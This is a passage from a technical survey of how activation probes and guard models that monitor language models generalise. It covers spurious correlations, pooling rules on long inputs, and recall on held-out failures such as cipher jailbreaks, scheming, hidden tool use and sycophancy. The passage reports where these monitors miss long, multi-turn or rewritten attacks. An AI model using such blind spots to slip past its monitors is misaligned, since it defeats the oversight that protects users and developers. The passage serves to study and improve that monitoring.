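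Restricting the directions a probe can use can sometimes help it generalize when enlarging it does not. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes a method that splits the activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A language model scores each component on whether the contrast between the examples at its two ends would carry over to other kinds of deception. The probe then trains only on the highest-scoring components. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the best choice of components on a test about insider trading, and 25% on a test about deliberate underperformance. The directions that an ordinary probe weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of its training set.

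## When extra parameters increase reliance on a spurious feature

In most of the experiments above, a larger model or probe kept a shortcut that a smaller one had also learned. Extra parameters can also make a classifier rely on a spurious feature where a smaller one would not. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on two image datasets and proved that it happens in a simple linear model. The effect depends heavily on how the developer trains the classifier, and some later studies found that larger models did better.

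### Worst-group error in small and large networks

Sagawa and colleagues group examples by their label and their spurious attribute. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blonde hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blonde men are the smallest of the four groups, with less than 1% of the training examples. In Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is the spurious attribute, because most waterbirds appear over water.

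Worst-group error is the error rate in whichever group the classifier handles worst:

Err_wg = max over groups g of P(wrong label | g).

Like coverage, it exposes a failure that a good average would hide.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence. Reweighting divides each example's loss by p_g, its group's share of the training set, which gives every group the same total weight. It requires group labels during training but not when the model is used.

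On CelebA, the researchers trained reweighted networks of the same design with widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test images. Wide networks classified every training image correctly, but their worst-group error on test images was above 60%.

The Waterbirds classifier is closer to a probe. It passes each image through a frozen, pretrained network, expands the resulting vector into random features, and applies logistic regression to those. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 random features. Among models with enough features to fit the training set perfectly, the lowest was 42.4%. On both datasets, average test error fell as model size increased, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

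The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blonde men and waterbirds on land, even though they had classified all the training examples from those groups correctly. They had fitted these examples using details that don't generalise, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorising.

Without reweighting, worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. Reweighting helps small models, but most or all of that benefit disappears as models get larger. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) confirms that ordinary training does poorly on minority groups, especially when the spurious feature is simple and strongly correlated with the label.

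### Why reweighting stops working

A model is overparameterised if it has more than enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. For a linear model, this means that the training data are separable: some weight vector w puts every example on the right side of the boundary. Let the margin of an example be m = y(w·x), where y is its label (+1 or −1) and x its features. When m is large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying the loss by a weight c gives

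c·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log c)),

so reweighting has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by log c. For an example with nine times the usual weight, the reduction is about 2.2.

If the data are not separable, margins stay limited and a shift of 2.2 can change which rule has the lowest loss. If they are separable, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up w. The margins then grow without limit, and a fixed shift becomes negligible. Reweighted and ordinary training end up with the same boundary, given by the smallest w that separates the data:

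minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

This holds in the limit of many training steps with no penalty on large weights. A developer who stops early or adds the penalty can keep some of the effect of reweighting.

To explain why the smallest separator would use the spurious feature, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model with three kinds of input: a core feature that reflects the label, a spurious feature that reflects the attribute, and N noise features that carry no information about the label or the attribute. Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about σ²_noise. If N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the model can memorise an example by adding a multiple α of its noise vector to the weights, which changes that example's score and barely affects the others.

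Memorising increases the norm. Suppose the other features leave an example short of the required margin by δ. The model needs α = δ/σ²_noise to make up the difference, which adds

α²σ²_noise = δ²/σ²_noise

to ‖w‖². The smallest separator therefore tends to be one that memorises few examples.

Now suppose the spurious feature has no noise and matches the label in the majority groups but has the opposite sign in the minority groups. A weight of 1 on this feature gives every majority example a margin of 1 and every minority example a margin of −1. Each minority example then falls short by 2, so a separator that relies on the spurious feature has

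‖w‖² ≈ 1 + 4n_min/σ²_noise,

where n_min is the number of minority examples. A separator that relies on the core feature faces a different cost. The core feature is noisy, so a roughly constant fraction of all n examples falls short, whatever their group. The paper proves that the squared norm of any such separator is at least a constant times n/σ²_noise. If minority examples are rare enough, the spurious feature gives the smaller separator.

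### A worked count

This example uses 3,000 training examples, 300 of them from minority groups, and a core feature that misfits a quarter of all examples. It assumes that every memorised example adds the same amount to the norm. The table shows how many examples a model must memorise under each rule, before and after the developer removes majority examples at random until 300 are left.

| Training set | Memorised with the spurious rule | Memorised with the core rule |
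|---|---|---|
| 2,700 majority, 300 minority | 300 | 750 |
| 300 majority, 300 minority | 300 | 150 |

On the full set, the spurious rule needs less memorising, so training favours it. On the smaller set, the reverse is true. Reweighting would not change either count in the first row. Collecting more data from the same source would increase both counts in proportion, to 3,000 and 7,500 with 30,000 examples, so the spurious rule would still need less memorising.

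In this simplified picture, a model large enough to memorise exceptions learns the spurious rule as long as the minority's share of the data is smaller than the core rule's error rate. If the core rule misfits 5% of examples, then examples that break the correlation must make up more than 5% of the training set. If the model is too small to memorise and the minority examples are heavily weighted, the spurious rule would get those examples wrong, so the core rule has the lower loss.

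Sagawa and colleagues ran a simulation with the same group sizes. The inputs were 100 core and 100 spurious features, and the noise variance was 100 times higher in each core feature than in each spurious one. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. A rule based on the core features alone would misfit about 16% of the examples, or roughly 480, which is still more than the 300 that a model using the spurious rule would have to memorise.

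Size stopped being harmful when the researchers made the groups equal, and also when they removed the signal from the spurious features. In both cases the best worst-group error came from a large model. The harm also depended on the spurious-to-core information ratio,

r = σ²_core/σ²_spu,

where σ²_core and σ²_spu are the variances of the noise in the core and spurious features. Small models did better than large ones only if r was at least 1, meaning that the spurious features were at least as informative about the attribute as the core features were about the label.

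### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 1 of the paper turns this argument into a proof that covers every separator, including those that use both features. Let p_maj be the majority's share of the training set and n_maj the number of majority examples. Suppose that

- p_maj ≥ 1 − 1/2001 and n_min ≥ 100,
- σ²_core ≥ 1 and σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)),
- σ²_noise ≤ n_maj/600².

Then there is a number N₀ such that, for every N > N₀, the smallest separator has

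Err_wg ≥ 2/3

with high probability over the training data. This is worse than guessing. With no noise features (N = 0), so that the model can't memorise, reweighted training gives

Err_wg < 1/4

if p_maj = 1 − 1/2001, σ²_core = 1, σ²_spu = 0 and the number of examples in every group grows without limit.

Because the majority fraction is large, few examples contradict the spurious rule, so a model that relies on it has few exceptions to memorise. The high information ratio lets the model fit the majority with that rule without memorising, whereas with the core rule it would have to memorise examples from every group.

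The theorem's conditions are extreme. The first two together require at least 200,000 majority examples for 100 minority ones, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a probe trained on a few hundred conversations. It proves that the effect can occur, and the simulation shows it at a ratio of nine to one. Sagawa and colleagues also note that the theory covers only spurious features that are less noisy than the core feature. A network might instead rely on a spurious feature because it is simpler, as in the experiments on simplicity bias.

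### Training on fewer majority examples

The worked count gives a reason to try discarding majority examples, which is called subsampling. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds, and then trained without weighting the examples. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average error. On CelebA, a large network reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, which was small and trained on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

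Subsampling increases average error when the traffic resembles the original training data. The widest CelebA network, trained normally on the full dataset, had an average error of only 4.6%.

Another option is a strong penalty on large weights, which stops a big model from fitting the training set perfectly. The penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models on both image datasets and in the simulation, but on CelebA a small network still had the lowest worst-group error.

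All these remedies need some examples that break the correlation. In the earlier toy example, the minority groups (harmful commands and benign questions) are empty, so weighting and subsampling can't help until the developer collects examples from them.

### Larger pretrained models

Monitors usually start from a pretrained language model. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the harm from size also appears in pretrained networks, using ordinary training without reweighting. On Waterbirds, replacing an 18-layer pretrained network with a 152-layer one reduced the worst-group error by about 18%. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On CelebA, size made no clear difference, and networks trained from scratch got neither better nor worse.

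The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that ordinary training with a wider last layer leaves the worst-group error high. Pham and colleagues' improvement came from enlarging the pretrained network instead. One plausible explanation is that larger pretrained networks represent the core feature with less noise. In the worked count, if the core rule misfits 5% of the examples instead of 25%, it needs only 150 memorised examples and beats the spurious rule without any subsampling. Likewise, a larger probe on the same activations only gains capacity to memorise, while a probe on a larger model may get a better signal.

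LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters and found that the effect of model size on worst-group accuracy depended on how they balanced the classes. Class balancing equalises the labels, for example toxic and non-toxic, and doesn't require labels for the spurious attribute. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy rose with size, by up to 12% for models that fitted the training set perfectly and up to 40% for models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse.

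The decline was most severe on CivilComments, the dataset closest to a guard model's task. Models classify its online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women, Muslims or LGBT people. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one.

The right method depends on which classes contain the rare examples. Removing examples from the larger class worked best on CelebA, where the only small group, blonde men, belongs to the smaller class. It did harm on Waterbirds because it removed some of the few landbirds over water. Giving the smaller class more weight, or sampling it more often, helped at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but the gains collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the few examples that the model is repeatedly trained on. The best result on CivilComments, a worst-group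 accuracy of 77.6%, came from reducing the class imbalance to three to one and then sampling the classes equally.

This matters for guard models because harmful conversations are usually rare in real traffic. A developer who gives those conversations extra weight and trains for a long time may conclude that a larger model doesn't help, when it would have helped if the same data had been balanced differently.

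### Recent studies of model scale

If a spurious correlation holds throughout the training data, the memorising argument implies that larger models should do no better, since even the largest can use the spurious rule without memorising anything. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built such a dataset for language models. Each subject area, such as places or creative works, had its own grammatical template, and the models learned to complete facts phrased in it. The researchers then tested the models on the same facts phrased in another subject's template. The table shows the scores of three instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models.

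| Parameters | Usual template | Template from another subject | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The drop shows no trend with model size. Larger models did better on paraphrases within the same subject, where the score rose from 0.53 to 0.84. A test made only of such paraphrases would have suggested that scale was fixing the problem.

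Leading commercial models also show signs of having learned accidental correlations from their training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched models from four companies for ordinary behaviours that appear in the wrong context. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, said that 5+8=13 was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correction. The researchers could not inspect these models' training data, but they traced many similar failures in Tülu 3, an open model, to patterns in its fine-tuning data.

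*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports the largest comparison, of 194 models that match images with text and have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models classified images by comparing them with written descriptions, without training on the task itself, so they are more like prompted monitors than guard models. The tests were ImageNet, a general test of recognition; CelebA; and UrbanCars, in which both the background and a second object can suggest the wrong type of car. The table gives overall accuracy for ImageNet and worst-group accuracy for the other two.

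| Measure | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change when only model size increases, in points | +2.63 | −0.56 | −4.22 |

The last row is the best evidence on size because the models in each comparison had the same training data and design. The correlation of 0.48 on CelebA is misleading because larger models tend to have more or better training data, and the benefit of size disappears when the data is held fixed, as it is here.

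Model size appears to have no dependable effect on UrbanCars, so the average loss there shouldn't be taken too literally. Of the 26 comparisons, 12 showed an improvement and 13 a decline, and individual changes were huge. In one family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% with the first increase in size, then rose to 50.4%. With a different set of written descriptions, the correlation for UrbanCars was 0.19 instead of 0.05.

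The content of the training data also seemed to matter. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two sets of models also differ in design, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides further evidence that training data matters. Fifteen large vision-language models often relied on spurious correlations, and fine-tuning on synthetic counterexamples helped even with kinds of correlation absent from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning also reduced overall performance somewhat.

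The effect of scale on prompted models can depend on what distracts them. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how much a model's score for a wrong word rises when that word appears in the prompt. As Pythia models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this increase fell from 4.85 to 2.06 when the word appeared in a false but meaningful statement, but rose from 1.68 to 2.78 when it appeared in random text. These distractions differ from a feature learned from labels, but the long transcripts a prompted monitor reads contain both kinds of distracting text.

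Longer reasoning, like extra parameters, can increase reliance on spurious features. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude models predicted students' grades less accurately the longer they reasoned, because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt fixed this.

### Linear probes with few examples

A linear probe has one weight for each activation dimension, so even this simple model can have enough weights to memorise its training set. The smaller of Wu and Wei's two probes, on a 7-billion-parameter model, has 3,584 weights, while Checkervarty trained probes on 590 synthetic conversations. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, and no activation vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear probe can produce any set of scores on those examples. A probe with 3,584 weights could therefore fit a dataset the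 size of Checkervarty's perfectly, even if the labels were random. By the definition above, such a probe is already overparameterised.

Theory suggests that penalizing large weights can make a probe rely more on a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in which the label depends only on the core features. With more examples than dimensions and no penalty, the model on average does not rely on the spurious features, but adding a penalty introduces some reliance. Under the paper's assumptions, the penalty that gives the best in-distribution test loss is in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on familiar data would therefore choose a model that uses the spurious feature.

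Bombari and Mondelli also proved that a heavily overparameterised model built on random features behaves like a linear regression with a penalty, even if the developer sets none. Their formula suggests that the same is true of a probe with more dimensions than examples. With the explicit penalty set to zero, the effective penalty τ solves

n = Σⱼ vⱼ/(vⱼ + τ),

where n is the number of examples and vⱼ is the variance of the activations along their j-th principal direction. Each term in the sum is at most 1, so τ has to be positive if there are more directions than examples. For 600 examples and 3,584 directions of variance 1, τ is about 5. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and the penalty suppresses the weak ones most. The probe therefore favours the feature that the model represents more strongly, as in the toy example. This extends their result beyond the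 cases they prove, so it is a reason for suspicion rather than a finding about monitors.

A probe that could memorise its training data doesn't always do so. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trained a 1,024-dimensional probe on 400 examples to tell reasoning questions from factual recall. A classifier restricted to a single direction matched its accuracy and AUROC to four decimal places, so the extra dimensions made no measurable difference. But this agreement doesn't establish that the shared direction is the right one. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a single direction almost perfectly separated the activations of models trained to answer wrongly from those of honest models, but paraphrasing the questions reduced the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59.

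A developer can check whether a probe can memorise its training data by shuffling the training labels and retraining with the same settings. If the probe still fits nearly all the shuffled labels, it can memorise, and giving extra weight to rare counterexamples may achieve little. Removing majority examples or collecting more counterexamples is then a better choice.

In the simulation, worst-group error rose mostly as the model grew large enough to fit every training example, then levelled off. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples is already past that point, so adding weights might do little further harm, while using far fewer might help. The best Waterbirds model used only 90 features, and the deception probes restricted to selected principal components also generalised better than ordinary ones. A direct test would vary the number of weights while keeping a fixed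 minority of counterexamples in the training data, but none of the probe studies discussed so far did this.

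## Long inputs and the way a probe combines its tokens

Besides its number of weights, a probe's design includes a rule for turning the activation vectors of many tokens into one score. This step, called pooling, matters most when the inputs in use are much longer than those in the training set. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this shift to longer inputs while building probes to detect misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. Changing the pooling rule or the training data had a large effect on the attacks their probes missed. Doubling the number of heads had a small effect on some probes and ruined others.

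### Four pooling rules

Suppose an input has n tokens, and xⱼ is the activation vector at token j. The linear mean probe scores every token with the same weights w and averages the results:

mean = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ.

The other probes first pass each vector through a small neural network, which turns xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. They have several heads. Each head h has a value vector vₕ that scores the tokens, and an attention probe also has a query vector qₕ that sets how much each token counts:

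attention = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ].

The fraction is a weighted average over all the tokens, and its weights are called a softmax. A maximum-pooled probe drops the weights and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

maximum = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

The rolling-window probe computes the attention average separately within every run of ten consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest result:

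rolling = Σₕ maxₜ [ Σ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ], with both inner sums running from j = t − 9 to t.

It learns the same kinds of vectors as the attention probe, and the window adds no weights. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier introduced a simpler version that takes a plain average in each window.

### How a long input dilutes a short passage

Suppose a mean probe with one head averages its token scores and flags an input if the result is above zero. The input contains 50 consecutive harmful tokens that score +10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 500-token input, the mean is (500 − 450)/500 = 0.1, so the probe flags it. In a 5,000-token input, the mean is (500 − 4,950)/5,000 = −0.89, so the probe misses the same passage.

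The table adds the other rules, assuming that the attention probe gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a benign one.

| Input length in tokens | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 6.59 | 10 | 10 |
| 5,000 | −0.89 | 0.85 | 10 | 10 |
| 900,000 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 10 | 10 |

Attention lets the probe catch the passage in longer inputs, but the probe still fails when the input is long enough. This probe misses the passage in inputs of more than about 10,000 tokens, and at 900,000 tokens it would need to give harmful tokens 1,800 times the weight of benign ones. A lower threshold would hardly help at that length, because the passage moves the mean by only 0.0006, and ordinary differences between benign documents would easily hide such a change.

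Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dilution is unavoidable when attention scores are bounded. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, then no token's weight can exceed

e^δ / n.

They measured an average δ of 5.69 in the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. With that value, 50 harmful tokens in an input of 900,000 could receive at most 1.6% of the total weight, but the example above requires 9.1%.

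Training could give a probe a larger δ than this, but a modest difference in scores is enough to classify short inputs correctly, so the training loss does little to widen it.

### Results on inputs of up to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short inputs, using activations from a middle layer of the model. Their listed training set had 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attack requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They tested the probes on nine datasets. Four were benign: ordinary short requests, short security questions that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations of the same kind, and long inputs. The other five contained short attacks, long attacks, multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten.

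The long inputs combined a short request with large amounts of code. The benign long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. The researchers set each probe's threshold on short validation data and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probes therefore have different false positive rates.

| Probe | Long inputs in training | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged |
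|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | No | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | No | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Yes | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling window | No | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The four probes differ by about five percentage points on short attacks, so a test on short inputs would have given little warning of the failure on long ones. The attention probe trained on short inputs flagged none of the long benign inputs and missed most of the long attacks, as expected from dilution. These results contradict the paper's claim that softmax weighting makes attention probes flag too much on long inputs.

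The gap between 1.34% and 3.03% is too small to rank the last two probes. The miss rates for probes trained on short inputs all match a whole number of misses out of 231, which suggests that the test contained about 231 long attacks and that the rolling-window probe missed seven.

### One architecture with two sets of training data

The two attention probes have the same architecture, but one caught 98.66% of long attacks and the other, trained on short inputs, caught 12.12%. An attention probe can therefore express a rule that works on long inputs, and Kramár and colleagues also conclude that it has enough capacity. Because the comparison works as a ceiling test, nearly all of the 86.5-point difference counts as a data limit in the earlier accounting.

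The probe trained on long inputs had a higher false positive rate, so part of its advantage may come from a looser threshold. It also needed a different training pipeline with smaller batches, because the activations for million-token inputs don't fit in the accelerators' memory. If that pipeline were better in general, it should have helped on other data too, but the two probes' error rates differed by less than eight points on each of the seven test sets without long inputs.

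The researchers trained each design 100 times. For the attention probe trained on short inputs, the run selected by validation loss had a test loss of 0.035, while the best run had 0.018. Missed long attacks made up a large part of the selected run's loss, so the best run probably caught many more long attacks. If so, training on short inputs can produce a good rule by luck, but selecting by loss on short validation inputs did not find it.

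Training on long inputs took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The rolling-window probe got a similar result without those extra resources because its design builds in the rule that a harmful passage's score shouldn't depend on how much other text surrounds it. The attention probe had to learn this rule from long examples. The rolling-window probe's advantage comes from a restriction on the rules it can express, just as a convolutional network's restrictions would have kept it from learning the location shortcut in the pictures of stars and moons.

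The linear mean probe may have a true capacity limit on long inputs, since it averages over every token whatever its weights are. Nobody trained it on long inputs, so the size of that limit is unknown. But there is good evidence that the averaging does harm. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a mean probe, then changed only how they combined its token scores after training. They took a moving average along the input, in which each new token counts for half, and used the highest value. The original mean probe did worse than the smallest guard model in their study. With the moving average, the probe ranked between guard models that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the protected model.

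A linear probe with a moving average produced many false alarms in the Gemini experiment. It missed only 1.73% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of long benign inputs and 75.41% of benign multi-turn conversations about security.

### More heads and more false alarms

Kramár and colleagues also increased the probe's capacity in several designs by doubling the number of heads from 10 to 20. The table shows the results on long inputs.

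| Pooling in training | Pooling in use | Heads | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | Rolling window | 10 | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Rolling window | Rolling window | 20 | 5.19% | 1.0% |
| Rolling window | Maximum | 10 | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Rolling window | Maximum | 20 | 0.0% | 6.53% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 10 | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 20 | 0.0% | 82.14% |

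The extra heads made little difference to the rolling-window probe but sharply raised the false positive rate of both probes that used a maximum. One probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of long benign inputs, which makes it useless on long inputs.

A simple calculation illustrates how this can happen. Suppose each benign token has a small chance p of scoring high enough on any one head to set off an alarm by itself, and that these chances are independent. With H heads and n tokens, the false positive rate is

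1 − (1 − p)^(Hn).

If p is one in 100 million, a probe with ten heads flags 0.01% of benign inputs with 1,000 tokens, but 8.6% of those with 900,000. With 20 heads, the rates are 0.02% and 16.5%. A threshold that works well on short validation data can therefore fail on long inputs.

In this illustration, doubling the heads at most doubles the false positive rate, which is far too little to explain a rise from 7.76% to 82.14%. The rise may be partly because the probe adds up the maxima of its heads. Suppose that longer inputs raise each head's maximum by half a standard deviation, that the heads vary independently, and that their sum is roughly normal. The increase in the sum's mean is then proportional to the number of heads, H, but the sum's standard deviation grows only with √H. If the threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.1% on short inputs, the rate on long inputs is about 7% with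 10 heads and 20% with 20 heads.

On short inputs, the actual probe with 20 heads also flagged more ordinary benign requests than the one with ten, 1.12% compared with 0.3%. These exact figures are unreliable, because each row in the table comes from a single selected run and results with maximum pooling varied widely between runs. But the probe with more heads also had more false positives in a second analysis, which gave missed attacks less weight in setting the thresholds. In that analysis, the maximum-trained probe's false positive rate on long inputs was 3.33% with ten heads and 23.40% with 20.

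Switching to a maximum after training can also cause mistakes. An attention probe that was trained without a maximum but used one afterwards missed no long attacks but flagged 43.97% of long benign inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks trained to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. These networks learn the priorities with small errors, which training on such small sets doesn't remove. In a set of thousands, the gaps between neighbouring priorities are smaller than these errors, and a strict maximum on the same weights picked the right item from only 36.3% of sets of 4,096.

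### Multi-turn conversations and rewritten attacks

Better pooling helped much less on the other shifts. The probes that flagged fewer than 2% of long benign inputs missed 22% to 63% of multi-turn attacks and 23% to 51% of rewritten attacks. The attention probe that used a maximum only at inference missed just 2.70% and 3.94%, respectively, but it also flagged 70.49% of benign multi-turn conversations about security.

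No probe did best on every test. The attention and rolling-window probes trained on short inputs each missed about 2.4% of known jailbreaks. An early design from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to search for better programs, missed 42.28% but flagged only 1.64% of the benign multi-turn conversations, the lowest rate of any probe.

Training on long inputs did not fix these failures either. The attention probe that missed almost no long attacks still missed 29.34% of multi-turn attacks and 35.50% of rewritten ones. A data limit is a plausible cause, since the listed training examples included 1.3% multi-turn attacks and no rewritten attacks. But Kramár and colleagues did not train a probe on large numbers of either kind, so the misses could also reflect a limit of the probes or of the single layer they read.

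### Choosing a design or a random seed

Training a probe many times and keeping the run with the lowest validation loss takes little compute, but it helped less than changing the probe's design. Compared with a typical run, the selected run had a test loss 0.008 lower on average across designs, and 0.003 lower in the median case. For typical runs, the test loss was 0.064 with the linear mean probe and 0.025 with the best design, a difference about five times the average gain from selecting a seed and about 13 times the median gain.

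The comparison somewhat understates how much the random seed matters. Picking the best run on the test data would have lowered the attention probe's loss by 0.020 from its typical value, about half the gain from changing the design. Validation data closer to the traffic the probe monitors might recover some of this. The advantage of the better designs also depends on the distribution shift. On public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, ordinary attention probes did about as well as any other design.

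### Pooling on other tasks

The best pooling rule depends on where the evidence lies in the input. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean, softmax and attention pooling detected high-stakes conversations better than maximum or rolling-window pooling. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context, so a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring passage discards useful information.

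Hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) can occupy a small part of a long answer, which favours maximum pooling over mean pooling. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), maximum pooling did better on three models at both answer lengths tested. On a 12-billion-parameter model, its lead in AUROC grew from 8.1 points with answers of up to 256 tokens to 12.1 points with answers of up to 1,024. It also grew on a 70-billion-parameter model, but shrank slightly on one with 8 billion.

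The way a probe combines its tokens can matter even when every text is short. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading only the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952, taking the maximum gave 0.885, and averaging over all tokens gave 0.853. Averaging over the response alone gave 0.932, so including the prompt caused much of the drop from averaging. Reading a different part of the model's layers changed the result by no more than 0.004.

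Some designs try to avoid dilution without letting a single token decide the outcome. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average scores over windows of 16 tokens during training, because one token with a misleadingly high score could otherwise flag a whole conversation. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) average the eight highest-scoring windows, so that one suspicious phrase has less influence. They argue that the training data alone can't explain these false alarms, because earlier probes still confused technical vocabulary with harmful intent after training on many benign scientific conversations.

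On conversations about chemistry, the new rule beat both the 16-token method and the rolling-window probe on all three models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the new rule scored 81.0%, the 16-token method 78.9% and the rolling-window probe 70.1%, measured as AUROC on a logarithmic scale of false positive rates. The first two scores are close, given that the new rule's score varied by 2.8 points between runs. The new rule still has difficulty with long, legitimate discussions full of technical terms, where many windows can look suspicious at once.

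He and colleagues also compared their full method, which adds a penalty for uneven scores on benign conversations, with a fine-tuned classifier. Their probe has 262,000 parameters, while the classifier added about 90 million to the same Llama model. The probe scored 76.3% on the chemistry tests against 66.4% for the classifier, and the two were almost equal on biology. On shorter, more general high-stakes conversations, the classifier scored higher, at 74.0% against 66.5%.

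## Guard models of different sizes on unseen kinds of failure

A guard model can learn a far more complex rule than a probe, because training changes how the language model itself processes the text. Developers can also enlarge it by starting from a larger pretrained model. Feng and colleagues trained guard models of six sizes on the same narrow data and tested them on MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), their benchmark of seven unseen kinds of failure. Average recall rose with size, but recall on three of the seven kinds stayed near zero at every size.

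### Failures held out of the training data

Most published guard models were trained on huge safety datasets, so researchers can't easily find a failure the models haven't seen. A benchmark of new failures would soon go out of date, because developers would add those failures to their training data. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own guard models and leaving known failures out of the training data.

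They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, and had a language model write replies with a chosen degree of harmful intent. A second model then scored how harmful each conversation actually was, and that score determined the conversation's label.

In four of the held-out kinds, the prompts look unlike the training prompts:

- Jailbreaks (583 conversations) disguise a harmful request, for example by writing it in a simple cipher.
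- In the missing-tools set (1,458), the assistant reports success after a tool returned an error, or pretends to have a tool that it lacks.
- In the hidden-tool-use set (1,488), the assistant secretly does something the user never asked for, such as emailing the user's data to someone else.
- In the insecure-code set (1,998), the assistant writes code with a security flaw.

In the other three, the prompts come from the usual source and only the reply is unusual:

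- Scheming replies (1,006) include visible reasoning about how to pursue a harmful goal without detection.
- Sycophantic replies (2,203) flatter the user extravagantly at the expense of the truth.
- Controlling replies (1,499) subtly push users towards actions that will hurt them.

The benchmark has 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so at a 1% false positive rate, the 22 or so highest-scoring ones determine each monitor's threshold.

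To check that the held-out kinds were absent from training, the researchers had a language model search samples of the data for each kind's defining property. It found a match in less than 3% of the guard models' training conversations for six of the kinds, but in 7.8% for controlling replies. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to mistakes by the language model. Still, harmful training replies could easily include advice that hurts the user, so controlling replies are probably the least novel of the seven.

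### Recall by kind at six sizes

The table gives the recall of each guard model without any additional detector. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Kind of failure | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 2, 27B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
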